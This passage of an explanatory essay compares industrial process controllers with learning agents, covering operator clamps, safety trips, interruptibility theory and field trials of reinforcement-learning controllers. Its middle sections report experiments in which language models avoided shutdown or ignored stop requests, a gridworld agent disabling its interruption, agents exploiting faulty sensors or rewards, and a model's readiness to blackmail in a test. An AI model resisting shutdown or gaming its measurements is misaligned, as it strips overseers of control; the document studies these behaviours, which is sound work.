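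Clamps also reduce the number of limits the controller can run the plant against. In the usual linear calculation, the optimiser can hold as many controlled variables at their limits as there are manipulated variables still free to move. If operators clamp three of four free flows, the optimiser can hold only one controlled variable at a profitable limit instead of four.

### Time switched on is a poor measure

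Plants commonly track a controller's service factor, the share of time it is switched on. A lecture by the Norwegian oil company Statoil describes normal operation as "at least 99% service factor". That is a reasonable minimum, but a clamped controller can meet it. If an operator restricts the heater's feed to between 44.9 and 45.1 t/h, the controller can stay on all month and score 100%, while the heater runs at 45.1 t/h and the plant earns $49 an hour less than it could. A manager who rewards high service factors may even encourage clamping, because it lets an operator neutralise a controller without switching it off.

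Forbes and colleagues list another common indicator, saturation, which is how often variables sit at their limits. Elnawawi's group plots the share of time each manipulated variable is free to move, using a chart that Kozub designed. Such charts show when a controller is stuck but not whether it should be, because a good optimiser also holds many variables at limits. To tell the two cases apart, an engineer needs to know who set each limit and how much it costs.

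### Pricing the operators' limits

Vargan, Puk and colleagues (*Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, 2024) built a tool that does this for a distillation column in a refinery's cracking unit. The column's controller handles 47 variables, with 58 upper and lower limits on the ones it controls or adjusts. The tool compares each limit in the controller's technical documentation with the value the operators have set. It also solves a steady-state version of the control problem using the operators' limits, which gives a shadow price for every limit, as with the heater.

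They applied it to 48 hours of data, one point an hour. At one of these points, eight limits were active. The column was already beyond one of them, so they set it aside. Four of the other seven were still at their documented values, including the three with the highest shadow prices. The tool advised leaving those four alone. A high shadow price means only that a limit is expensive, and a limit that protects the equipment may be worth its cost. The remaining three were upper limits that the operators had tightened:

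| Controlled variable | Operators' limit | Documented limit | Gain per unit | Gain from restoring this limit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 368 | 369 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| 8 | 316 | 326 | 9,999 | 99,990 |
| 1 | 191.5 | 195 | 93.2 | 326 |

The gains are in the units of the controller's objective, which may not be money. The tool ranks limits by shadow price, the gain per unit of change in the limit, so the first two rank equally even though restoring the second would recover ten times as much. An engineer should therefore multiply each shadow price by the distance to the documented limit before deciding where to start.

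A shadow price can be misleading for larger changes, so Vargan and colleagues checked the ranking by restoring each tightened limit in turn and solving the problem again. The order was the same at all 48 points. At the point in the table, the only noticeable difference was for variable 1, which had a shadow price of 100 and a measured gain of 93.2 per unit. According to the history, operators had tightened the limit on variable 20 for 12 hours and then put it back, which looks like a response to a temporary disturbance. The group recommended a closer look at the other two limits. The refinery now uses the procedure.

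Testing limits one at a time can miss a clamp that has little effect until another is lifted. Suppose operators have capped the heater's feed at 45 t/h and lowered its temperature limit to 491 °C. The feed reaches its cap with the tube at 490 °C, so the temperature limit has a shadow price of zero. Lifting the cap alone gains only $5, because the tube reaches 491 °C when the feed reaches 45.5 t/h. Restoring both limits gains $50. Engineers can find the second clamp by repeating the analysis after each restoration.

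### A clamp may stand for a missing constraint

The tool calculates what a clamp costs but has no information about why the operator set it. Boder lists a missing constraint among the main reasons operators switch controllers off. The original design may have omitted the constraint, or the constraint may have started to matter only later. A missing constraint can also lead an operator to set a clamp.

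Suppose a pump downstream of the heater vibrates badly when the feed exceeds 46 t/h, and the controller does not account for vibration. An operator caps the feed at 46 t/h to protect the pump. The shadow-price calculation puts the loss from the cap at $40 an hour, but an engineer who restores the old limit for that reason may wreck the pump. It would be better to measure the vibration and add a limit on it to the controller. If the pump vibrates only in hot weather, the controller can then run at 50 t/h the rest of the time, which a fixed cap would prevent.

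Other clamps have less to do with the process. An operator may distrust a wrong model, may have missed the training, or may prefer to run the unit by hand. Engineers can tell these cases apart only by talking to the operators. Boder advises engineers to ask several shift operators during the design how they run the unit, which limits they watch and what they do when one gets close. A clamp that remains after its original cause is gone is a reason to talk to them again.

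### Should operators be free to change limits?

According to Boder, most plants let operators change the controller's limits and drop any variable that isn't critical. A few lock most of the limits, so operators can only change the essential ones and switch the controller on or off.

Locking the limits prevents clamping. An operator who dislikes what the controller is doing has to switch it off, so the engineers have to deal with the cause and the service factor becomes a more reliable measure. But Boder notes that locking may discourage good operators from thinking about how to run closer to the right limits. And if one thermometer becomes doubtful at three in the morning, an operator who can't tighten a single limit has to switch off the whole controller.

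Kern reports in *Advanced process control* that planners, engineers and operators set the limits together, and that most limits rarely change, while a handful vary with feedstock, season or equipment out of service. Kern sells a rival to MPC, but this observation doesn't depend on that. Since most limits rarely change, the observation suggests locking those and leaving the handful that vary adjustable. A plant could also let operators tighten any limit for one shift, with a stated reason, and ask the next shift to renew it. The tighter limit shouldn't lapse without someone's approval, because the problem that prompted it, such as a faulty pump, may remain.

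### Helping operators understand the controller

An operator who doesn't understand why a controller acts as it does has little basis for deciding when to overrule it. *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) analysed the mental work of operators who supervised MPC. It found that the displays of the time, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, didn't support monitoring, diagnosis or control well. The group designed a graphical display to show what the controller was doing and why. Two decades later, industry contacts told Elnawawi's group that plants had not adopted it as widely as expected and that many of the original problems remained.

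Operators can mistake correct controller behaviour for an error. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a paper dryer in which two steam pressures control the moisture at two points. When one pressure reaches its limit, MPC lets the first moisture fall below target so that the second can get closer to its target. To an operator used to single loops, the controller seems to have overreacted.

In a large unit, the cause of a controller's action may be far from where it acts. At the Burnaby Refinery, the cracker's controller suddenly cut the feed. Elnawawi and colleagues traced this to a column well downstream, where the controller had been adding steam for hours to boil off excess light gas. The pressure drop across that column then surged, and the controller reduced the feed to relieve it. To find the cause, they narrowed 108 variables to about 30 by keeping only those that had reached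 or left a limit around the time of the cut. They got informal feedback on the method from plant engineers but did not formally test whether it helps.

Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators where the controller expects to take the plant and which limits are holding it back. They also warn that an operator, instead of switching the controller off too readily, may leave everything to it and blame it for every problem. At Saudi Aramco, which has more than 100 MPC controllers, they saw clearly better use of the controllers at sites where operators had basic training and talked regularly with engineers. Well-run sites may both train their operators and use their controllers better, so training may not explain the whole difference.

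### Why a trip has its own sensor and logic

Even well-informed operators can be too slow, so plants have emergency trips, which shut equipment down automatically when a reading passes a set value. *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, defines the safety system as including everything a safety function needs in order to work, including utilities. If a trip shared the optimiser's thermometer, that thermometer would be part of the safety system too.

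The frozen thermometer shows why a trip should not share a thermometer with the controller. The reading was stuck at 498 °C while the controller raised the feed by 1 t/h every minute. A trip set at 510 °C would cut the fuel in the sixth minute if it had its own thermometer, but it would never act if it used the frozen reading.

As an invented example, suppose the controller dangerously overheats the tube once in ten years and the trip fails one time in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, they happen together about once in a thousand years. But if a fifth of the controller's failures come from a thermometer it shares with the trip, faults in that thermometer alone make both fail about once in fifty years.

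Sharing a thermometer between the controller and the trip is riskier when the controller is an optimiser, because an optimiser exploits any low reading on the thermometer it uses. If the trip has its own thermometer, the optimiser doesn't use those readings, so it doesn't tend to exploit their errors. The two thermometers must not share calibration errors, though, and a trip that nobody tests properly may be no more use than the jammed alarm at Texas City.

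The trip needs separate logic for a similar reason. IChemE's *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations* is an October 1981 newsletter by Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the chemical company ICI. It describes a microprocessor that was supposed to switch off all its outputs if the power failed for more than 20 seconds. Instead, it opened every valve and restarted every pump. Many companies at the time kept computers out of trip systems because software faults can stay hidden until a rare combination of conditions triggers them. By 1987, plants were increasingly using programmable controllers for trips (Margetts, 1987). A trip can run on software, but an error in the optimiser's program should not be able to disable the trip.

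### The reactor computer that held everything still

Kletz's newsletter also describes an accident at another company that shows why a fallback needs its own specification. A computer controlled a batch reactor, which makes a product one batch at a time. The designers had programmed the computer to respond to any plant fault by sounding an alarm and leaving everything it controlled unchanged.

Operators had just added catalyst to the reactor, and the computer had begun to increase the flow of cooling water to the condenser, when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. The computer sounded the alarm and held the flow at its low starting value. The operators went to check the oil and found that the level was normal. Meanwhile the reactor overheated, and its relief valve opened and discharged the contents into the air.

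Holding every output constant makes sense when a plant is in a steady state, and it is roughly what happens when an operator switches off an MPC controller. But the heat in this reactor was rising, so the cooling had to rise too. No other single response would have suited every stage either. Full cooling would have helped here, but in a reactor that is still receiving feed, it can slow the reaction, so that unreacted material builds up and later reacts all at once. Margetts likewise says that how to shut down a batch process in an emergency depends on the state of the process.

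The designers had done a hazard study, but they had treated the computer as a black box. Kletz recommends asking exactly what the computer will do for each possible deviation, including loss of power and loss of a signal, and what will follow in each mode of operation. A plan to rely on the operator needs the same scrutiny. In another of Kletz's cases, a computer printed a long list of alarms after a power failure. The designers had assumed that the operator would shut the plant down immediately, but the operator watched the list, wondering what to do.

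### Whether a learning agent has reason to avoid interruption

A trip cuts the heater's fuel regardless of the controller's output. The controller has no variable for being switched off, so it can't take a shutdown into account when it plans. A reinforcement-learning agent may learn to make interruptions less likely if they reduce its reward and one of its actions can do so.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a small example. An agent crossing a simulated warehouse earns 50 points at the goal and loses 1 for every step, for up to 100 steps. On the direct route, it has a 50% chance of being stopped until time runs out. A longer route passes a button that disables the interruption. If the direct route takes 6 steps and the detour 10, the direct route is worth

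0.5 × (50 − 6) + 0.5 × (−100) = −28,

while the detour is worth 40. An agent that maximises this reward learns to press the button.

Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning methods don't teach an agent to avoid its supervisor, provided the supervisor overrides the agent's actions instead of halting it. Suppose that after an agent enters a corridor, its best next action is worth 10, but half the time a supervisor forces an action worth 2. Q-learning values the corridor by the best next action, which gives 10. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually followed, which gives an average of 6. If a detour that avoids the supervisor is worth 8, the Sarsa agent takes it, while the Q-learning agent still uses the corridor.

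This result holds only if the Q-learning agent still explores enough, according to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), so the supervisor can't interrupt it all the time while it is learning. Policy-gradient methods, the main methods for training language models by reinforcement learning, have the same weakness as Sarsa, though a simple modification sometimes removes it. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving an interrupted agent into a simulation where it appears to keep earning reward, but this removes the loss of reward from interruption only if the simulation is good enough.

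### Deferring because the human may know better

Another line of theory gives the agent a positive reason to accept shutdown. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose an action is worth either 10 or −10 to the person. The agent gives it a probability p of being good, and the person judges it wrongly with probability e. Then

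value of acting at once = 10p − 10(1 − p),

value of letting the person decide = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e.

With p = 0.5, acting at once is worth 0 and deferring to an infallible person is worth 5. With p = 0.9, acting at once is worth 8 and deferring to a person with error rate e is worth 9 − 10e, so the agent should defer only if the person errs less than 10% of the time. If the agent is already certain, it gains nothing by deferring.

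The result therefore depends on the agent's uncertainty and the person's judgement. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that it also assumes the agent is already trying to serve the person's interests, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an agent that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, get that information and then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. Milli and colleagues add that when people make mistakes, an agent with a good model of their preferences can serve them better by not always obeying. Plants that lock their limits accept a similar argument about operators, but they do not restrict the off switch.

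The philosopher Elliott Thornley drops the assumption that the agent shares the person's goals. Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what would happen if it kept running will try to prevent shutdown, and one that prefers what would happen if it were shut down will try to cause it. One condition is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the shutdown button. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that some natural solutions reject this condition, and argues that much more evidence would be needed to show that agents would resist shutdown when the stakes were catastrophic.

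### Experiments with language models

Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who told 13 models partway through a series of maths problems that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced avoidance to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in the third. Researchers at DeepMind later found that telling three leading models how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening, eliminated the avoidance. Much of it may therefore have come from unclear or conflicting instructions.

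*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models 63,000 times by inserting stop requests into recordings of computer tasks. The models could check whether a request came from an authorised operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of task, and the highest failure rate for any one model on one type of task was 11.7%. Some carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, often because they put the task first. In recordings of real developers' sessions, though, nearly a fifth of the failures came from models that agreed to stop but chose the wrong command.

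Most of the models complied less often in runs without the means of checking. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised stop requests in files that the models read during their tasks. One model that nearly always obeyed genuine requests stopped for 26 of 32 hidden ones. The model that most often ignored genuine requests on the same kind of task stopped for none of the hidden ones.

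## Learned controllers in working plants

Few reinforcement-learning agents have run real equipment. In 2024, Lawrence and colleagues still counted reinforcement learning among the methods with only niche uses in the process industries. The best-documented trials took place in commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that ran the cooling plants of two sites. DeepMind and Google built it with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems. One site was a university campus, and the other combined a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

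### The agent's specification

A chiller plant makes cold water for air conditioning. Large refrigeration machines called chillers take heat out of the water, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. Normally a program with fixed rules decides how many chillers, towers and pumps to run and at what settings. In the trials, the agent made most of these decisions every five minutes, and the existing control loops carried them out.

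| Part of the specification | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | Use as little energy as possible in the chiller plant |
| Observations | 50 sensor readings and equipment states, chosen from 176 |
| Actions | 12, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers |
| Action constraints | 59, which the agent must never break |
| Observation constraints | 24, which it may break slightly |

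The reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step, so without constraints the best policy would have been to switch the plant off. The constraints therefore had to cover comfort and everything else the owners wanted.

An action constraint concerns only the agent's own outputs, such as a chiller setpoint between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C). Software can check it before sending the command. An observation constraint concerns what a sensor will read later, which depends on the weather and the building as well as on the agent. Some of these limits were complicated, such as a temperature limit that depended on six other quantities combined through nested minimums and maximums.

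### Filtering out risky actions

The agent used ten neural networks with the same structure. Each started from different random weights and was trained on the data in a different order. For any proposed action, they predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each constrained sensor would reach.

Every five minutes, the program generated up to 100,000 actions that satisfied the action constraints. For an upper limit on a sensor, it kept an action only if

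average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit.

If the supplied water must stay at or below 45 °F, an action with an average prediction of 44.6 °F and a standard deviation of 0.2 °F passes because the sum is 44.8 °F. An action with an average of 44.2 °F and a standard deviation of 1.1 °F fails because the sum is 45.3 °F. The second action has a lower average, but the networks' predictions for it vary more, so the program adds a wider safety margin.

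The agent similarly added the standard deviation to the predicted power of each remaining action and chose the action with the lowest total. In one step out of twenty, or about 14 times a day, it explored instead. For these steps it subtracted the standard deviation, which favoured uncertain actions, and picked at random, with better-scoring actions more likely to be chosen. The filter still applied, so the agent explored only actions that it predicted to be safe.

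The filter's margin of one standard deviation is thin. Even if the networks' disagreement measured their error accurately and the errors were normally distributed, an action at the edge of the filter would break the limit 16% of the time. The filter also misses any error that all ten networks share, and an ensemble of learned simulators has the same weakness.

This kind of error appeared early in the project. The rule-based controller had used many of the same settings throughout its records, so the networks could predict well without using the actions. The inferential sensor fitted to records with constant pressure had the same defect.

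The engineers found the problem by taking a recorded situation, changing one action and comparing the change the networks predicted with the expected one. For example, records showed that two chillers use more power than one when the building needs about 700 kilowatts of cooling, but less when it needs about 2,800. The engineers tested a few dozen such relationships. The average error on these tests became the main criterion for putting a new model into service, and they accepted a larger ordinary prediction error to reduce it. They also trained only on data from the agent's own operation, although the rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much.

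Engineers wrote rules to choose the number of running chillers and used the networks for the other settings. They did this because a chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, and a 15-minute prediction is too short to show whether the chillers left running will be enough for that long.

### Returning to the old rules

The rule-based controller stayed in place and ran the plant by default. The agent's recommendations took effect only after an operator switched AI control on. The plant returned to the rule-based controller automatically if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or if no action passed the filters. Trane and the agent's developers could also disable the agent by hand, and Trane then had to switch AI control back on before the agent could resume. The building-management system checked each action and could change it before it reached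 the equipment.

This fallback is better than holding every output constant, which caused the accident in Kletz's batch reactor, because the old rules keep responding to the weather and the load. But a breach that the sensor doesn't register won't trigger the fallback.

### Savings on alternate days

To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues had the agent and the rule-based controller run each plant on alternate days for three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week. They dropped the two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller. To keep cool weather from being counted as savings, they grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

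The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the lower figure to the campus and the higher one to the mixed-use building. The agent met the observation constraints about as often as the rules did. The rules were a better baseline than usual because engineers had tuned them while preparing the plants for the trials.

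This is much stronger evidence than the refinery optimiser's predicted gains, because it compares measured energy under two controllers. But the trials took place between the cool and warm seasons, and the agent saved least when heat and load were high and the equipment had little spare capacity. A midsummer trial would probably have shown a smaller saving. Luo and colleagues also didn't have time to remove the safeguards one by one, so the results can't show how much each contributed. The 2026 survey treats the trials as two field experiments, not as evidence of a broad, lasting rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) likewise finds that evidence from deployment has lagged behind the algorithms.

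### Conflicting limits and missing prices

Facility managers could easily tell when something was wrong by looking at a situation, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance as a set of inequalities. The first list of constraints was therefore partly wrong, which the engineers discovered in two ways.

Sometimes the agent produced no action. The engineers traced these failures to constraints that could not all hold at once. Some of these constraints depended on values that the managers had chosen. The engineers worked out with Trane which constraints were necessary. They also regularly compared the agent's decisions with those of the old rules. Several times, the rules had taken an action that the agent would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. The engineers and Trane then relaxed those constraints.

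Both methods find limits that are too tight, but neither finds missing limits, which leave the agent with too many actions. The old rules' past use of an action is only partial evidence that it is safe, since the agent may combine it with settings the rules never used. Having a manager review the agent's decisions would be a better way to find missing limits, because managers were good at judging particular situations.

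A penalty for each breach would have avoided the empty lists, because the agent could always have taken the action with the best overall score. Luo and colleagues decided against this after finding it very hard to get specific penalty values. For each of the 24 observation constraints, somebody would have had to decide how much extra energy use was justified to avoid a breach of a given size. They also could not guarantee that future readings would stay within a hard limit. They settled for a filter that keeps readings within the limits if its predictions are correct, and adjusted it by hand where necessary.

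Someone still has to choose the filter's settings, such as how many standard deviations to add and how large a breach to tolerate before the old rules take over again. But these settings concern degrees and flows, which a facility manager can judge more easily than how many kilowatt-hours a degree is worth. The filter also puts the limits ahead of saving energy, as a ranked controller does, except that this agent handed back control of the plant when its limits conflicted.

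### A sensor that read 2 °F high

Luo and colleagues list several improvements that the agent discovered. One involved two temperature sensors that disagreed. Each chiller held its setpoint using a sensor that measured the water leaving it, and a separate sensor in the common supply pipe measured the water going to the building. The upper limit of 45 °F applied to the supply sensor's reading.

The chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the supply sensor, so with the setpoint at 45 °F, the supply sensor read 43 °F. The agent was trying to make the water as warm as the limit allowed, because warmer water takes less energy to produce. It chose a setpoint of 47 °F, which brought the supply reading to 45 °F. Luo and colleagues describe this as correcting for a miscalibrated sensor.

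Whether it was an improvement depends on which sensor was right.

| Which sensor was wrong | True water temperature, setpoint 45 °F | True water temperature, setpoint 47 °F |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor, 2 °F high | 43 °F | 45 °F |
| Supply sensor, 2 °F low | 45 °F | 47 °F |
| Both, by 1 °F each | 44 °F | 46 °F |

If the chiller's sensor was wrong, the old setpoint made the water colder than necessary, and the agent saved energy without breaking the limit. If the supply sensor was wrong, the agent exploited the fault by running the water 2 °F above the limit, just as the heater's controller overheated its tube. The readings, the chosen setpoint and the measured energy saving would be the same either way. The agent had learned only which setpoint gives which supply reading, which contains no information about the true temperature.

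The trial report shows that the two sensors disagreed and that the supply reading met its limit. Such disagreements are clear in a plot from periods with only one chiller running, because both sensors then measure nearly the same water. Chilled water normally warms a little on its way through a building, so the supply sensor should read the same as the other sensor or slightly higher. A supply reading 2 °F lower suggests that at least one sensor was wrong.

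The plot shows a large jump after technicians recalibrated the chiller sensors, which suggests that somebody had found them at fault. But Luo and colleagues don't report what reference the technicians used. If the technicians adjusted the chiller sensors to match the supply sensor, later agreement between them wouldn't show that the supply sensor was accurate. Luo and colleagues also don't report an independent measurement of the water temperature in the 47 °F case. Their explanation may well be right, but the published evidence isn't enough to confirm it.

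A plant with several chillers could often tell from its own records which sensor is wrong. If each chiller runs alone for a while and only one reads 2 °F above the supply sensor, that chiller's sensor is probably wrong. If they all do, the supply sensor is more likely to be wrong, unless a technician calibrated all the chiller sensors with the same faulty reference. A portable thermometer of known accuracy would give a more direct answer. Until then, the specification could apply the 45 °F limit to the higher of the two readings. This would keep the setpoint at 45 °F, which would waste some energy if the supply sensor is right.

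Repairing either sensor can make the agent suddenly break its limit. Suppose the agent is using 47 °F when a technician corrects the chiller's sensor. The water is then really at 47 °F, and the supply sensor reads 47. If the technician corrects the supply sensor instead, the water stays at 47 °F and the reading rises to 47. In both cases, the agent is still relying on the relation between the sensors that it learned before the repair. It would relearn that relation slowly, because the networks retrained every day on all the data so far, and one new day makes up only about 3% of a month's data. Engineers should therefore enter any recalibration into the agent's training program, or run the plant on the old rules until the agent has relearned the relation.

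The engineers also found sensors that had stuck, jumped or reported impossible values, and some whose units differed from those in the constraints. An error in units can disable a limit. Water at 15 °C is much too warm for air conditioning, but a sensor reporting in Celsius would give a reading of 15, which easily satisfies an upper limit of 45 meant in Fahrenheit. Automatic checks caught many data problems during the trials, but the engineers found others only by watching the agent closely or investigating why it had lost control of the plant.

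### Good in simulation, worse on the real system

The cooling agent learned on the real plants because its developers had no accurate simulator. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that trained in a simulator. The agent controlled a heating network at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has a gas boiler, two gas-fired units that produce heat and electricity, a storage tank that the agent could charge or discharge, and a buffer tank.

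The reward combined money with penalties for missed temperature targets, frequent starts and short running times. Its designers set the weights using the existing rule-based controller as a reference. They gave the agent three choices for each of four pieces of equipment, 81 combinations in all, and blocked any action that would stop a heat-and-power unit within three hours of its start.

| | Simulation, rules | Simulation, agent | Real system, rules | Real system, agent |
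|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of test | 90 days | 90 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Operating cost per kWh | 8.8 cents | 7.2 cents | 8.3 cents | 8.6 cents |
| Supply temperature below target | 1.1 °C | 0.9 °C | 1.1 °C | 3.5 °C |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂ per kWh | 266 g | 242 g | 280 g | 276 g |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the agent cut costs by 18% and supplied heat slightly more reliably. On the real system, it cost about 4% more than the rules and fell more than three times as far short of the target temperature as the rules did. The agent's average daily reward fell from −15 in simulation to −99 in reality, while the rules' average fell from −20 to −32.

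Three days are too few to show that the agent costs more, and the real tests started from different tank temperatures. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss because it is much larger. Lademann and colleagues conclude that the simulated performance did not fully transfer to the real system.

Before training, engineers had calibrated the simulator with measurements from the factory. Over two days, its electricity and gas totals were within 6% and 5% of the measured totals. Matching total energy use does not show that the simulator correctly predicts how each action changes the tank temperatures. Several fitted parameters also ended up at the edge of the range the engineers had allowed, which suggested an error in the model or the measurements.

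The agent behaved oddly even in simulation. It used the storage tank constantly, switched frequently between charging and discharging, and never ran the second heat-and-power unit. This steadied the temperatures but did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues blame this behavior mainly on the lack of forecasts, the reward weights and the discounting of later rewards.

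The factory kept its rule-based controller as a fallback. In production mode, this controller took over when the middle of the buffer tank went below 45 °C or above 85 °C, and the agent resumed automatically once the temperature was back in range. The target at the top of the tank was 70 °C, so this range protected the equipment but could not prevent a shortfall of 3.5 °C. Because the agent resumes automatically, it can also bring the tank back to the same limit repeatedly. A rule that disables the agent after a few such returns would bring in a person.

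### Watching an agent before it takes control

One way to expose such problems is to run an agent in shadow mode, where the system records its recommendations but does not carry them out. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent run this way, meant to control the cold-water valves of 104 hotel air-conditioning units. The first version trained in a simulator built from past records. Like the regression that linked extra steam with impurity, the simulator had the effect backwards for some rooms, so closing a valve seemed to cool the room. The current version instead learns each night from recorded operation.

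The reward gives comfort a weight of 0.4 and energy a weight of 0.6. Ali and colleagues give no reward for using less energy than the target, because a controller could easily have exploited such a reward by closing the valve. Suppose a comfortable room that uses its target amount of energy scores 0, and using no energy earns an energy score of 1. Closing the valve would then earn 0.6 for energy and lose at most 0.4 for discomfort, so it would score at least 0.2 more than keeping the room comfortable.

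This removes the bonus, but the controller could still score better by leaving a room hot. The discomfort penalty stops growing once the room is 2 °C from its setpoint, so leaving it hot scores better if cooling it would add more than 0.4 in energy penalties. The designers have to check that the weights prevent this on the hottest days.

Software with no learned parts limits the agent's changes to each valve to ten percentage points every five minutes, so a valve needs at least 50 minutes to go from closed to fully open. This protects the equipment from sudden moves, but a policy could still close a valve gradually and keep it closed. A separate model, which uses no output from the agent, estimates what the building would have consumed without the agent. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that only a trial with the agent in control can show whether it outperforms the existing controller.

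### Chemical plants

Some chemical plants use learned models only to advise. Evonik reported in November 2026 that models trained on more than a million simulated operating conditions recommend settings to operators in Marl and Antwerp, who make the final decision. The models do not use reinforcement learning. Steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications.

Since 2022, the synthetic-rubber company ENEOS Materials has let an agent directly control two valves on a column that purifies butadiene at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the agent. Operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which conventional controllers had not managed well.

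*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports the safeguards that ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura described at a Yokogawa conference. The agent first trained in a simulator built from plant data. Engineers sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain its behaviour or if its energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. It controlled the valves itself only after that, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks, which block dangerous operations automatically, stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. Bloor and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee stable control.

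During the first 35 days of automatic control, the agent needed no manual takeover and made no product outside its specification. Staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recalled that operators still phoned several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The staff say the operators are now comfortable with it. It keeps the level within 5% of its target, and they hope to narrow that to about 2%. By 2026, Sakura reported more than four years of operation without model-related problems.

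In a joint announcement with ENEOS, Yokogawa (2023) reported that steam use fell by 40% compared with when operators maintained the level by hand. The companies don't describe alternating days or adjusting for weather and feed, so the figure is less certain than the cooling trials' 9% and 13%. Their accounts also don't give the reward formula, although Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, called reward design the key to the method.

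It is also unclear whether the agent copes with changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement says that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The later interviews page describes a new version that started in April 2022, after such a shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but they do not establish that one unchanged model has run since the first test.

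Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses several coordinated agents to control a process that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas with a solvent called an amine. Steam then drives the gases out of the solvent so the plant can reuse it. Yokogawa (2025) trained and checked the agents in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep that system's safety functions.

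Early results showed 10% to 15% less amine and steam use and about 5% less electricity use, with a detailed evaluation still under way. The announcement doesn't report the purity of the treated gas or how close it came to its limit. An agent can save steam by cleaning the gas more efficiently or by cleaning it less thoroughly. If the gas analyser's impurity readings were too low, less thorough cleaning would look like better efficiency.

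## Where trained AI agents differ from plant controllers

The cooling agent looked for the lowest predicted energy use at every step, so it still used its objective when it ran, as an MPC controller does. With most agents built on language models, training uses the reward to adjust the numbers inside a network, which then acts without computing the reward.

### Repairing the sensor after training

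Suppose someone trains a network to run the heater while the thermometer reads 5 °C low. The network might learn to raise the feed until the reading reaches 500 °C, or to hold the feed at 52.5 t/h. Both habits produce the same feed and the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either. If a technician then repairs the thermometer, a network with the first habit would adjust the feed, while one with the second would keep it at 52.5 t/h.

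| Controller | Feed after the repair | True tube temperature |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | 50 t/h | 500 °C |
| Network that learned to follow the reading | 50 t/h | 500 °C |
| Network that learned to hold the feed | 52.5 t/h | 505 °C |

If the product then began to sell at a loss, MPC would cut the feed as soon as someone entered the new price. Both networks would keep the feed running as before until someone retrained them.

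*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known case in which a video game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states the general rule that training spreads a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that training reinforces, regardless of why the designer gave the reward.

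Some behaviour doesn't come from a reward, so an engineer who inspects only the reward will miss its cause. Developers also train language models to imitate example answers, often written by another model, called the teacher. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines odd traits that a version of Google's Gemini picked up this way, including confusion about dates and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed these two traits, but deleting the same prompts from the training data did not.

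The contrast with MPC is partial. A coding agent that writes a program, runs the tests and revises until they pass is optimising against a measurement while it works, much as a plant controller does. It also has its instructions available as text. Even so, Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that an agent's goal may gradually shift over a long run, even if it was well specified at the start. An MPC controller solves for the same objective in every cycle unless a person changes it.

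### Actions and harms that nobody can list

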